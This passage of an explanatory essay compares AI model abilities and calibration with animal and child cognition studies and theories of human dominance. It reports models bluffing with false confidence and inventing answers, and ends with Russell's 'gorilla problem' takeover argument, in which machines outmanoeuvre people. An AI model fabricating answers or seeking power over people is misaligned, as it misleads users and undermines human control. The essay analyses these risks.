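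That estimate deserves some caution. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. The measure also covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real improvement. Employees' guesses in informal polls went as high as twelvefold, but METR treated these as very weak evidence. Even if one person writes code twelve times faster, the company as a whole might move only twice as fast.

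The new mathematical proofs are original, but they don't contradict all this. Mathematicians had already posed the problems and agreed that they were important, and a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study, however, had to decide for themselves which experiments would give a convincing answer.

### Knowing when an answer may be wrong

A researcher also needs to know how far to trust her own results. A person or model is well calibrated if, among all the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% are right. To measure this, testers sort the answers into groups by stated confidence and calculate

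calibration error = √( Σ (n/N) · (c − a)² )

where n is the number of answers in a group, N is the total, c is the group's average confidence and a is the share that were right. If a model claims 90% confidence in everything and gets 10% right, its error is 80 percentage points.

The first leading models to take Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult collection of academic questions, had calibration errors of more than 70 points. Margondai and colleagues also cite work from 2024 in which models nearly always claimed 80 to 100% confidence, whether they were right or not. The exam's difficulty made the models' calibration look worse. A model that always claims 90% confidence would, by luck, be perfectly calibrated on an easy test where it got 90% right.

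One cause is the way developers and testers score answers. Suppose a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A model should then always guess, even with a 5% chance of being right. If a wrong answer costs k points, guessing pays only when the chance of being right is above

k / (1 + k)

With k = 1 the threshold is 50%, and with k = 9 it is 90%. Developers can therefore discourage bluffing by changing how they score answers. Margondai and colleagues cite a proof that a well-calibrated language model must sometimes invent rare facts, so better scoring won't remove the problem completely.

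In late 2025, Khoja and Hiscott reported that GPT-5 made up answers to more than 30% of the questions in a test of obscure facts. Anthropic's Claude models did this much less often, though still more than people. Since the gap between models and people differs so much from company to company, ordinary engineering can probably reduce it.

It is fair to call models badly calibrated, but it is hard to tell how much better people are. Margondai and colleagues say that human experts typically know the limits of their competence in a way that models don't, which is plausible for a surgeon who refers a patient to someone else. But psychologists have known since the 1970s that people are overconfident too, especially on hard questions, and nobody has given specialists the same exam as the models and asked how sure they were of their answers.

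### Work around the house

People are still far better than machines at housework. Stanford's AI Index reports that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. The comparison assumes a human score of 100%, which is a safe assumption for jobs like putting away dishes. A robot may fail because it misjudges where a glass is, plans badly or has clumsy hands, and the overall success rate doesn't show which of these caused a failure.

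In 2025, AI models fell short of people partly because of weak perception. Khoja and Hiscott describe IntPhys 2, a test in which a model watches a video and judges whether the events in it are physically possible. The best models did only slightly better than chance. Leading models also scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual IQ test when someone described the pictures in words, which suggests they could reason about the patterns but had trouble seeing them.

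Hendrycks and colleagues leave motor skills out of their definition of AGI because they want to measure minds rather than bodies. An AI could therefore score 100% and count as AGI without being able to make a bed.

### Which human advantages have shrunk

People have lost most of their lead on questions and tasks that a computer can grade, which suit reinforcement learning. Their lead has also shrunk on unfamiliar puzzles and games and, more slowly, in spatial reasoning. On part of a spatial reasoning test called SPACE, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in 2025, against a human average of 88.9%.

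Three other areas show much less sign of change. In research, it may take years to find out whether someone chose a good direction, so a model gets little feedback to learn from. A robot has to practise in real time, can break things, and needs a body for every copy, although simulations and large fleets could provide more experience. Memory across sessions is limited because developers don't yet have a good way to update a model's weights every day. Khoja and Hiscott considered this the only gap on Hendrycks and colleagues' list that needed a breakthrough. Khoja nevertheless estimated a 50% chance that a publicly released model would score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

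The evidence that these three advantages have lasted is weaker than the evidence that others have shrunk. Testers have run FrontierMath on successive models, so its scores show a trend. The 12% for household robots is a single result, and the zero for memory describes models from 2025 and earlier. A current model with its notes switched on might well score above zero on the same memory tests.

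## What cognitive tests on apes, ravens and children show

Psychologists who test animals often find abilities as uneven as GPT-5's. Their results help show whether one species gets ahead of another because it is cleverer in general or because it is better at a few things.

### Sixteen tasks for apes and toddlers

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. They wanted to know why people can do so much more than apes, whose brains are about a third the size. One possibility is that a larger brain improves all mental work, including memory, learning and planning. If so, children too young for school should beat apes by a similar margin on all kinds of tasks. Another possibility, which they call the cultural intelligence hypothesis, is that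 people are mainly better at learning from others and communicating with them, and pick up most of their other skills that way as they grow up. Young children would then be ahead only on tasks that involve other people.

The chimpanzees lived in sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo and were ten years old on average. The orangutans lived at a care centre in Indonesia and were six years old on average. The children came from a German city. None of them had seen the tasks before. Each worked alone with a human experimenter for three to five hours spread over several days, though the children had a parent in the room. In most tasks the experimenter hid a reward, and the participant had to point to the right place. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

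| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remember where a reward is | 91 | 95 | 85 |
| Track a reward that moves out of sight | 79 | 64 | 60 |
| Track a reward on a rotating tray | 55 | 56 | 46 |
| Track a reward when its location changes | 57 | 70 | 47 |
| Choose the larger of two amounts | 71 | 66 | 64 |
| Choose the larger amount after an addition | 64 | 69 | 61 |
| Find a reward by the noise it makes | 85 | 61 | 56 |
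| Find a reward by the bump it makes | 83 | 68 | 64 |
| Reach a reward with a stick | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Choose the tool that will work | 71 | 61 | 63 |
| **Physical average** | **68** | **68** | **59** |
| Solve a problem after a demonstration | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Understand a cue such as pointing | 84 | 63 | 65 |
| Point out a hidden reward to someone | 72 | 74 | 73 |
| Adapt gestures to where someone is looking | 59 | 34 | 26 |
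| Follow someone's gaze | 45 | 22 | 17 |
| Understand what someone is trying to do | 85 | 59 | 56 |
| **Social average** | **74** | **36** | **33** |

Children and chimpanzees did equally well, on average, on the physical tasks, but children did about twice as well as either ape species on the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that the children's advantage was mainly social.

But both averages depend heavily on a single task. Chimpanzees did three times as well as children at reaching a reward with a stick, and each participant tried this only once. Herrmann and colleagues took the physical average from three separate scores, for space, quantities and causality. Without the stick task, the children's physical average would rise to about 73% and the chimpanzees' would fall slightly, to 67%. In the social tests, the demonstration task had only three trials but accounts for about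 two thirds of the gap. Without it, children would still be ahead, by 20 percentage points instead of 38.

Apes may do badly after demonstrations partly because they learn from them differently than children do. *Information-seeking in humans and great apes* (Moore, 2025) explains that an ape watching someone use a tool mostly pays attention to where the tool touches things, then works out its own technique. Children copy the movements themselves, even when they can't see what the movements are for. The apes' approach is sensible for cracking a nut, but it wouldn't work for learning a word, which a learner has to copy accurately.

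Lucky guesses also affect the scores. Participants could get many of the physical tasks right by guessing, but few of the social ones, so one can't compare the two averages directly. If guessing succeeds with probability c, a common correction is

(score − c) / (1 − c)

With two cups to choose from, c is one half, so the children's 85% on the noise task becomes 70% and the chimpanzees' 61% becomes 22%.

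Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that a purely social explanation doesn't easily account for the children's lead on the noise and bump tasks. In both tasks, the participant has to infer something invisible from its effects. People's goals and beliefs are invisible too, so perhaps children are better at understanding hidden causes in general, including social ones. Herrmann and colleagues think that even then the ability probably evolved for understanding other people and was only later applied to physical objects.

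### Bonobos and ravens

Bonobos, chimpanzees' closest relatives, have a somewhat different profile. Herrmann, Hare and colleagues (2010), in *Differences in the Cognitive Skills of Bonobos and Chimpanzees*, gave the tasks to 34 bonobos and compared them with the same 106 chimpanzees. Bonobos did better at following gaze and understanding intentions (about 53% correct against 40%), while chimpanzees did better on tools and causality (66% against about 51%). The two species didn't differ clearly on the other four groups of tasks. Both differences remained when the researchers compared the bonobos with only 34 chimpanzees, matched for age and sex.

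These differences fit how the animals live. Wild chimpanzees use many kinds of tools to get food, while bonobos rarely use any but are more cautious and more tolerant of each other. The two species separated only one or two million years ago, so specific abilities can apparently change fairly quickly. But the bonobos tested all lived in one sanctuary and the chimpanzees in two others, so differences in upbringing could explain part of the result.

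Ravens are a more surprising comparison, because their ancestors separated from those of mammals about 300 million years ago. In *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020) left out the stick task and adapted 15 of the tasks for eight hand-raised ravens, which answered by pecking or pointing with their beaks. The researchers tested the birds at four, eight, twelve and sixteen months of age, though one stopped cooperating in the second round.

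The ravens did about as well as chimpanzees and orangutans at judging quantities and understanding intentions, slightly worse on causality and communication, and clearly worse at tracking objects in space. They scored highest on quantities. They did about as well at four months old as they did a year later.

Pika and colleagues describe the ravens as on a par with apes except in spatial skills, but the evidence for equality is weak. They tested only eight ravens, which were four pairs of siblings, and a study that small can easily miss a real difference. The test of whether the species had different patterns of strengths gave a borderline p-value of 0.059, meaning that differences at least as large would turn up about 6% of the time if the patterns were really the same. Pika and colleagues call this result significant, although the usual threshold is 5%.

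Results from other animals suggest that these tasks don't rank species reliably. According to Pika and colleagues, another team found that macaques and baboons did about as well as the great apes on most of them. A third team tested four parrot species, which did no better than chance overall, although parrots have done impressively in other experiments. The ravens worked with the two people who had raised them, whereas the parrots' testers hadn't raised the parrots. Either ravens are much cleverer than parrots or a bird's relationship with its tester makes a large difference.

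### Ayumu and the vanishing numerals

In 2007 a young chimpanzee, Ayumu, became famous for beating university students at a memory test. *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* describes how Inoue and Matsuzawa taught three chimpanzee mothers and their young to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen. Ayumu's mother, Ai, already knew numerals from earlier research. In a harder version, white squares covered the remaining numerals as soon as the chimpanzee touched the lowest one, so it had to remember where the others had been.

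For the comparison with people, the screen showed five numerals, such as 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9, for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds before white squares covered them. The player had to touch the squares in the right order. A random guess would be correct once in 120 attempts. The shortest display left too little time to look around the screen, so the player had to take in all five numerals at a glance.

Ayumu, Ai and nine students took this test. With 650 milliseconds, Ayumu and the students got about 80% right, according to Society for Science's *Primate memory showdown*. With 210 milliseconds, the students fell to about 40% but Ayumu stayed at nearly 80%. Ai did worse than the average student. Inoue and Matsuzawa concluded that young chimpanzees have a better working memory (the memory that holds information in current use) for numerals than adult humans. They compared Ayumu's ability to eidetic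 imagery, which lets some children keep a detailed picture in mind after a brief look.

However, Ayumu had practised far more than the students. He had been working with numerals since 2004, and he completed ten sessions of 50 trials in the final test, while each student completed one. *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans* (Silberberg and Kearns, 2009) reports that two people both became as accurate as Ayumu after practising the task.

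Many people heard about Ayumu's success but not about the objection. In *Chimps 1, Humans 0*, Collins (2012) described videos of Ayumu that the economist Colin Camerer had shown at a conference. Collins later learned that other researchers had already refuted the claim, and he published a correction, *Humans 1, Chimps 0*. In it he quotes a 2010 letter to the journal Science by Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson, who pointed out that the students compared with Ayumu had had no practice. Cook and Wilson also trained two students, and both did substantially better than Ayumu.

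Four trained people are enough to show that humans can do the task, but not how quickly they learn it compared with chimpanzees. Ayumu was also the best of the young chimpanzees, so the original study compared an unusually good chimpanzee with average students. Unequal practice also made it hard to compare people with AI models on the ARC puzzles.

Matsuzawa didn't accept that practice explained everything. After the rebuttals, he told a scientific meeting in Boston that chimpanzees "have a better working memory than us", according to The Independent. He has reported that Ayumu got about 80% right with eight numerals shown for 210 milliseconds, a much harder test than the five numerals Silberberg and Kearns used. One of his explanations is that people can't help connecting a numeral with its name and meaning, which gives them more to remember. *The Chimp Challenge* describes an online version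 of the test that was open to anyone. People did better on it than the 2007 results suggested, even though they still knew the numerals' names and meanings.

People do better than chimpanzees on broader measures of working memory. Read, Manrique and Walker (2022), in *On the working memory of humans and great apes*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that chimpanzees can hold two items in mind, give or take one, while human adults can hold seven, give or take two. They put chimpanzees at the level of a child of four or five. The figure of seven probably exaggerates the gap, since people reach it partly by using strategies such as grouping items, and some psychologists put the basic human limit at about four.

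Another team had 13 zoo chimpanzees search containers for food and remember which ones they had already tried, with a 15-second wait between choices. Some remembered at least their last four choices. In SEED Lab's *New study on chimpanzee working memory*, Christoph Völter, one of the researchers, compares the chimpanzees to seven-year-olds. Estimates of the equivalent human age therefore differ by two or three years depending on the task, but nobody who used these broader tests puts chimpanzees ahead of human adults.

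### Where animals do better than people

Some birds have a much better memory for places than most people do. Bräuer, Hanus and colleagues (2020), in *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition*, report that Clark's nutcrackers and marsh tits can remember more than 100 places where they hid food several months earlier. In 1992 Russell Balda and Alan Kamil published an experiment in which nutcrackers buried seeds in a room with many sand-filled holes. More than nine months later, the birds still found their seeds more often than they would have by chance. Great tits, which steal food rather than store it, can remember where a marsh tit hid its food after only watching it.

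Comparisons between the memory of nutcrackers and people are inexact because researchers rarely give people the same task. Nutcrackers must remember where they stored food to survive the winter. Few people have ever needed to remember 100 holes in the ground, and most would draw a map instead. People who train for memory contests, however, learn long lists by imagining each item at a place along a familiar route.

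Pigeons have beaten people at a well-known probability puzzle, the Monty Hall problem. A prize is behind one of three doors. After the player chooses a door, the host opens one of the others, always one without the prize, and offers the player the chance to switch. The first choice is right one time in three, so switching wins two times in three. In the experiment that Bräuer and colleagues describe, pigeons learned to switch on nearly every trial. People tended to match the odds, switching only about as often as switching won. Someone who switches two thirds of the time wins with probability

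2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9

or 56%, compared with 67% for someone who always switches.

People may do worse because they are looking for a rule that would win every time, a habit that is useful in many other situations, but no such rule exists here. The pigeons hadn't worked out the probabilities either, but had learned from many rewards which choice was rewarded more often. A person who understood the puzzle could have explained the best strategy to everyone else in a minute.

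Chimpanzees have also done well in competitive games. In a 2014 study by Christopher Martin, Camerer, Matsuzawa and colleagues, two chimpanzees each chose left or right on a touch screen. One got food if their choices matched, and the other got food if the choices differed. The researchers compared the choices with the game's equilibrium, in which neither player could do better by changing how often it chose each side.

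Suppose the player who wants a match gets three pieces of apple for matching on the left but only one for matching on the right. The opponent gets two pieces whenever the choices differ. At equilibrium the opponent chooses left with a probability q that makes both sides equally good for the matcher:

3q = 1 × (1 − q), so q = 1/4

The opponent should therefore choose left only a quarter of the time. The chimpanzees' choices were very close to the equilibrium and adjusted when the researchers changed the rewards. Two groups of people who played similar games were further from the equilibrium.

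Martin and colleagues suggest that chimpanzees may have a special talent for competition. But they tested only a handful of chimpanzees, all used to touch screens, who played each other rather than people. Playing the equilibrium also isn't always the best way to win, because a player can do better by exploiting an opponent who chooses left too often. Still, the result is hard to explain if people are better than chimpanzees at all kinds of reasoning.

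### How the tests can mislead

Nearly all these experiments had a human tester, so the children dealt with a member of their own species while the apes dealt with a member of another, through a mesh or a window. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies using the social tasks found no sign that it mattered whether animals dealt with people or with their own species. They also found that the apes were more willing than the children to approach new people and objects, so shyness can't explain why the apes did worse.

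Other experiments are less reassuring. Ravens start to follow another raven's gaze at about eight weeks old but don't follow a person's until about seven weeks later, according to research that Pika and colleagues cite. Pika and colleagues also suspect that their ravens saw the experimenter as a rival for the food, which might have lowered the birds' scores. When chimpanzees had to beg people for food, they seemed to understand little about what others could see. But when Brian Hare and others then had two chimpanzees compete for food, the chimpanzees took account of what their rival could see and had seen, according to Bräuer and colleagues.

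An animal's upbringing can also affect its test results. Chimpanzees and bonobos raised in human homes or similar surroundings understand a person's pointing, but other captive chimpanzees usually fail to use it to find hidden food. Some researchers took this failure to mean that apes can't understand that someone is trying to tell them something. Moore concludes instead that these chimpanzees aren't paying attention to the right thing. The sanctuary apes had an upbringing somewhere in between, since people had raised them together with other young apes, so their scores may be a poor guide to what wild apes can do or to what apes could learn with a different upbringing.

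Most tests rely on sight and hearing, the senses people use most. Researchers have tested dogs mainly with sights and sounds, although dogs learn about the world largely by smell. People would seem much less intelligent than dogs if they had to find a reward by its scent. The choice of reward can also matter. Many experiments on patience use money as the reward for people but food for animals. People were much less patient when one team gave them food too, and in one such test chimpanzees waited longer than adult humans.

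Comparing two-year-olds with apes of about ten also often causes confusion. Herrmann and colleagues chose children of that age to see what people can do before school and years of conversation have changed them, and the comparison is reasonable for that question. It doesn't show that people are no better than chimpanzees at physical problems, because an adult would get nearly all these tasks right. The two groups were also at different stages of life, since most of the chimpanzees were years past infancy and the children had been talking for only about a year.

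### One intelligence or many?

By the age of two and a half, children are far ahead of chimpanzees at copying but no better at adding quantities or tracking rewards that change places. These results don't fit the idea that a larger brain gives people the same advantage at everything. Bräuer and colleagues argue that cognition is not a single ability on which all species could be ranked. They think each ability evolves in response to particular demands, so skills that occur together in people need not occur together in other animals.

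Dogs are very good at understanding human gestures, but they cooperate poorly with each other, and wolves are better than dogs at using physical clues to find hidden food. New Caledonian crows make elaborate tools in the wild but don't seem especially good at learning from other crows. On physical puzzles unrelated to their tools, they often do no better than other members of the crow family.

Pika and colleagues draw a different conclusion from their tests on ravens. They had expected the birds to do better on social tasks than on physical ones, but the birds did about equally well on both, which suggested a more general intelligence. They also point to a reanalysis of the chimpanzees' and children's scores from 2007, which examined which tasks the same individuals tended to do well on. The tasks did not divide into a social group and a physical one, and only the spatial tasks formed a group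 of their own.

The reanalysis casts more doubt on how Herrmann and colleagues describe the children's advantage than on the advantage itself. Children still copied and followed gaze far better than apes, whatever one calls those abilities. The reanalysis also tests whether individual chimpanzees that are good at one task tend to be good at others, which is a different question from whether chimpanzees on average are better at some tasks than others. A species could have some general intelligence that helps with everything and also be unusually good at a few things. That seems to fit the evidence better than purely general or purely specialized intelligence, though too few ravens were tested to settle how much of their ability is general.

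No one could tell from these tests alone that humans run the sanctuaries. Ayumu's ability to take in numerals at a glance and the nutcracker's memory haven't given either species any power over people. The chimpanzees and bonobos that Herrmann and colleagues tested were all orphans of the illegal bushmeat trade, and they depended on people to protect them from other people.

The children's lead in copying seems more relevant to power than the other differences, because copying lets knowledge build up over generations. But humans are the only species that dominates all the others, and they also differ from apes in language, hands and group size. Tests on individuals can't separate the effects of these differences.

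## Why humans came to dominate other animals

Humans may dominate other animals because individual humans are smarter, because they cooperate unusually well, or because they inherit knowledge that earlier generations built up. Each explanation suggests a different danger from machines. Other proposed causes include long-distance running and a better diet that could support a larger brain (*Through Time and Across Traits*).

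### Cleverer individuals

In *The Cognitive Niche*, Pinker (2010) argues that humans live by reasoning about cause and effect and by cooperating. Most animals and plants evolve defences against being eaten, such as speed, armour or poison, and the animals that eat them slowly evolve ways round those defences. People can invent a trap or learn to cook the poison out of a root within a lifetime, while the animals and plants they eat need many generations to evolve a response. Pinker thinks this gives humans a tremendous advantage. Large animals seem to have died out in many places soon after people first arrived.

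One example is how the Yanomamö of the Amazon hunt armadillos. The hunters recognise an active burrow by the insects around it, fan smoke inside and seal the other exits. Once, after they had dug several holes and missed the animal, a man tied a knot in the end of a vine, pushed it down the tunnel and twirled it while others listened from above for the knot. They dug where they heard it and found the armadillo at once. The hunters had learned some of this method from earlier generations and improvised some of it on the spot.

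Brains in the human lineage roughly tripled in size over the last few million years. But brain size is a poor guide to intelligence, since an elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as ours. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel therefore counts neurons in the cortex, the outer part of the brain, which handles much of planning and reasoning. By her counts, people have about 16 billion and African elephants fewer than 6 billion. Other researchers, however, counted about 37 billion in the long-finned pilot whale, which doesn't dominate other animals the way humans do. Whales have no hands and can't light fires, so even if cortical neurons are what make an animal intelligent, intelligence alone isn't enough for dominance.

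If individual intelligence explains human success, clever people should be able to work out how to live in an unfamiliar place. They should also usually understand why their tools work, because someone would have had to reason that out before others could learn it.

### Shared goals

The psychologist Michael Tomasello emphasises shared intentionality, the ability to form a goal together and act on it as "we". Two people carrying a table both know they are trying to get it through the door, and each adjusts to the other. On this view, even young children should differ from apes more in how readily they share goals and attention than in how they handle objects. The children's lead over apes on social tests fits that prediction.

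Hawkes (2023), in *Life history impacts on infancy and the evolution of human social cognition*, objects that the benefits of cooperation today can't explain why it evolved in our ancestors but not in those of chimpanzees. She thinks cooperation began in infancy. When human ancestors moved to places where small children couldn't feed themselves, grandmothers helped feed them, so mothers could have the next baby sooner. Infants then had to compete for the attention of several adults, and those who were good at engaging people were more likely to survive.

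Hawkes also doubts that large brains evolved because they made people clever. Across mammals, brain size closely follows how long development takes. A human takes about 1,000 days to go through steps in brain development that a mouse completes in about 30, and grows many more neurons at each step. So large brains may have been a by-product of slow development, though they could still have made humans powerful.

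Another theory holds that large brains evolved for outwitting other members of the group. Baimel, Juda and colleagues (2021), in *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner*, tested whether children first use their social skills to compete or to learn. They had 280 children aged about three to seven watch two adults play a game in which one divided four stickers between two baskets and the other chose a basket. The child then replaced the adult who divided the stickers, and could either exploit what she had seen of the opponent's choices or copy the adult she had replaced. Children kept copying through four rounds, even though this sometimes lost them stickers. Those who were better at working out what other people think copied fewer of the adult's pointless actions, such as tapping each sticker twice. The study suggests that children use social skills to learn before they use them to compete,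 although they may simply have thought the adults were showing them the rules.

### Inherited knowledge

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, accept that people are probably better than chimpanzees at planning and causal reasoning. But they argue that nobody is clever enough to work out alone how to live in even one habitat. The Inuit of the central Arctic, for example, needed technologies that each took generations to perfect: clothes made from the skins of caribou killed in autumn, lamps that burned seal fat, snow houses, and short bows that they strengthened with woven sinew because they had no suitable wood.

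Copying doesn't automatically help a group, however. Suppose a good hunting method is worth 10 to a hunter, but working it out costs 2 in time and injuries, which leaves 8. A copier avoids the cost, so copying spreads. But conditions change, and the more copiers there are, the more often they copy each other's outdated methods. If a copier ends up with a good method with probability p, copying stops spreading when

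10p = 10 − 2

or p = 0.8. Copiers then also get 8 on average, and the group is no better off than before anyone copied.

Copying benefits the group only if it leads to better methods, and Boyd and colleagues describe how it can. People can work out the easy things themselves and copy the hard ones. They can make a small improvement to a bow that is already good, which is much easier than designing one from nothing. They can also copy different features from several successful people, producing a better bow that nobody designed.

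Improvements can even come from embarrassment. In 1824 a respected Greenland hunter, Jens Reimer, imitated European rudders by fixing a wooden plate to the stern of his kayak, hoping to keep it steady enough to fire a gun. It worked badly, but younger hunters copied him. They were ashamed of their crude versions and hid them below the waterline, where the plates did steady the kayak. Over the next 50 years, hunters refined them into a proper keel.

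People often rely on methods they don't understand, as we would expect if culture explains human success. Fijian women avoid certain fish while pregnant, which protects them from toxins, but they give quite different reasons for the rule. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* uses Henrich's example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Long soaking and toasting make it safe. Harmful amounts of cyanide can remain after the bitter taste has gone, so a clever cook who trusted her own judgement and stopped early could slowly poison her family.

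### Evidence on brains and culture

In the 1840s, ice trapped Sir John Franklin's two ships off King William Island in the Canadian Arctic. The expedition had a large library and food for three years, but the crew starved where Inuit had lived for centuries. Boyd writes in *Culture* that all 129 crew members died. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island, starting in 1903. He learned from the Inuit how to make skin clothing and hunt seals, and he and his men survived.

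Boyd and colleagues say that Franklin's men were naturally as intelligent as the Inuit and had two years to use that intelligence. The comparison is imperfect because the men had scurvy and perhaps lead poisoning, and such a large party might have starved there even with Inuit skills. But Amundsen's success shows how much someone can gain from the right teachers.

The long delay between modern brains and modern power also suggests that brains alone weren't enough. People with brains about as large as ours lived some 300,000 years ago, yet farming is only about 12,000 years old and industry less than 300. Barak and Edelman say the scientific revolution increased the world's economic output 10,000-fold. Common historical estimates of growth since 1500 are closer to a few hundredfold, but human brains can't have improved fast enough to explain even that.

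The delay is weaker evidence about dominance over other animals, which began much earlier. People had reached Australia by 45,000 years ago and the Arctic Ocean by about 30,000 years ago, with stone tools and no farms. Skulls suggest that the brain's shape, as opposed to its size, became fully modern only between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago, so some change in individual ability could have helped people spread.

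Researchers have also tested what people can invent without culture. *Young children spontaneously invent wild great apes' tool-use behaviours* (Reindl, Beck and colleagues, 2016) describes 12 games based on techniques that wild chimpanzees and orangutans use. In one game, modelled on fishing for termites, a child had to fish pieces of scouring pad out of a box with a stick. Nobody showed the 50 children, who were between two and three and a half years old, what to do. In 11 of the 12 games, at least two children used the tool correctly, though children got the reward in only 32% of attempts. They succeeded more often with techniques that are common among wild apes (44%) than with rare ones (19%).

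The exception was cracking a nut with a hammer. In *A cross-cultural investigation of young children's spontaneous invention of tool use behaviours* (2020), Neldner, Reindl and colleagues repeated the games with 151 children aged two to five from Bushmen communities in South Africa and from an Australian city. Children in both groups invented all 12 techniques, including nut-cracking, although the Australians did so more often.

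These results suggest that people start with roughly the same talent for tools as other apes and get most of their lead from what they learn. But the children received a suitable stick along with each puzzle, whereas an ape has to find one. The studies also don't show whether an adult who grew up without any culture would be better with tools than an adult ape, and nobody could ethically test that.

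### The tools that Tasmanians lost

If culture depends on people learning from each other, a group that becomes too small or isolated should lose skills. Joseph Henrich argued in 2004 that this had happened in Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. Archaeologists had found that Tasmanians later stopped making bone tools.

In Henrich's model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few learners get lucky or have a good idea and do better. The average change in skill from one generation to the next is

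b(ln N + 0.577) − a

where N is the number of learners, a is how much skill a typical copy loses, and b is how much the learners' results vary. More learners mean a better chance that someone surpasses the teacher. If a is seven times b, a group needs about 620 people to keep the skill. If the skill is harder to copy and a is eight times b, it needs about 1,670. A shrinking group should therefore lose its most difficult skills first.

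Critics have attacked both the model and the use of Tasmania as an example. *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* reports Bentley and O'Brien's objection that the result may depend on strong assumptions about how skill varies and how reliably people copy the best. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) found that population matters much less under a different definition of complexity. Tasmania may also be a bad example. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* cites a review which found that Tasmanians lost simple bone tools but made more complex things, including canoes and clothes.

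The same paper describes an experiment in which people made paper planes after seeing the work of one, two or four others. The planes flew further over successive generations only when people had one model to copy, and those planes improved only about as much as the planes of people working alone. Seeing more planes may have given people too much to keep in mind. But a paper plane is so simple that trial and error works well, so it is a poor test of how people learn to make something as complex as a kayak.

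Other evidence supports Henrich. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* reports that among 40 small farming and herding societies, those with more people had more kinds of tools for getting food, and that population accounted for 27% of the variation. But better tools can also feed more people, so the tools may have caused the larger populations. *Insights into drivers of mobility and cultural dynamics of African hunter–gatherers* found that in simulations, contact between camps could preserve complex skills even when people were thinly spread. Complex skills may therefore depend on how many people learn from each other rather than how many live together.

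The Polar Inuit of Greenland are a better example than the Tasmanians. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed many of their older, knowledgeable members, and custom required the survivors to bury the tools with the dead. For about 40 years the group had no kayaks, fish spears or bows. People remembered these tools but couldn't make them. When Inuit from Baffin Island arrived around 1862 and showed them how, they took up the tools immediately and their population grew, though they were presumably no more intelligent than before.

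### Chimpanzees and bumblebees

In 2011 Boyd and colleagues knew of no convincing case in which another species had gradually built up skills too complex for individuals to learn alone. Two experiments published in 2024 have made this difference between humans and other animals less clear. In one, Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave chimpanzees in a Zambian sanctuary a box that released peanuts if they pulled out a drawer, held it open, put in a ball and pushed the drawer shut. None of the 66 chimpanzees worked this out in three months. After the researchers trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups, 14 others learned to do it.

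Alice Bridges and colleagues ran a similar experiment with bumblebees. A bee had to push aside one tab and then another to reach sugar water in a box. Bees left alone with the box never managed it, and even the bees the researchers trained needed an extra reward for the first step. But 5 of the 15 bees that spent time with a trained bee learned the whole sequence without that reward.

So animals can learn from each other a skill that they failed to invent. In both experiments, however, human trainers introduced the skill and no animal improved on it, so the experiments show one ingredient of cumulative culture but not the accumulation itself. *The origins of human cumulative culture* argues that most of the mental abilities once thought to explain human culture exist to some degree in other species, with humans at the high end of a continuum.

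The explanations also depend on each other. Pinker thinks that know-how, language and cooperation each made the others more valuable, and Henrich thinks that a growing stock of knowledge favoured brains better at acquiring it. *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* notes that cumulative culture emerges only above certain levels of individual problem-solving. A reasonable reading is that intelligence and cooperation made culture possible, and culture then produced most of the difference in power. How much each contributed early on is still uncertain.

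### The gorilla problem

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, uses human dominance as a warning about AI. The ancestors of humans and gorillas separated about ten million years ago, and gorillas' survival now depends on what people decide. As You On AI's *Stuart Russell* summarises his "gorilla problem", Russell asks why we should expect to do any better if we create something much more intelligent than ourselves. The argument has roughly these steps:

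1. Humans have power over gorillas because humans are more intelligent.
2. Machines much more intelligent than people would gain power over people for the same reason.
3. People are likely to build such machines.
4. The machines' goals may leave out much of what people need.
5. People may therefore end up as dependent as gorillas, and may do badly.

No malice is necessary. Farmers who clear a forest usually have nothing against the gorillas in it.

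"Intelligence" in the first step can mean either the intelligence of one person or what humanity can do together. If individual intelligence was decisive, the argument extends easily from gorillas to machines, and the danger is a single machine that reasons much better than people. In Pinker's account of hunting, people beat their prey by inventing new methods faster than the prey can evolve defences. A machine might likewise find weaknesses in computer networks or laws faster than people could repair them. But people can reason about an attack while it is happening, which gorillas and armadillos can do only to a small extent.

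If shared goals were decisive, a brilliant machine working alone would be less worrying than many ordinary machines with a common aim. It would also matter whether machines can really share goals with people, or only with each other.

If culture was decisive, humans dominate other animals collectively but not as individuals. A lone person in a forest has little power over gorillas. A comparison with AI would then have to consider how machines learn from each other and from people, how fast they learn, and how many do so.

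### Two conclusions from culture

Barak and Edelman find the cultural explanation reassuring. They think that individual intelligence hasn't limited humanity's achievements since people began to speak, and that our lead over chimpanzees in passing on knowledge is arguably more important than our lead in intelligence. They compare this with computing, where a simple machine that passes a certain threshold can in principle carry out any computation, given enough time and memory. Beyond that threshold, the limit is the resources of the whole system, not the complexity of its parts. They suggest that humans passed a similar threshold, and they doubt that there is a second one, which the usual story of AI takeover needs, beyond which machines would be as far above us as we are above other animals.

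The comparison leaves out speed. Two computers may be able to solve the same problems, but if one takes a second and the other a century, the slower one would lose any contest between them. Machines might therefore gain a decisive lead without passing another threshold.

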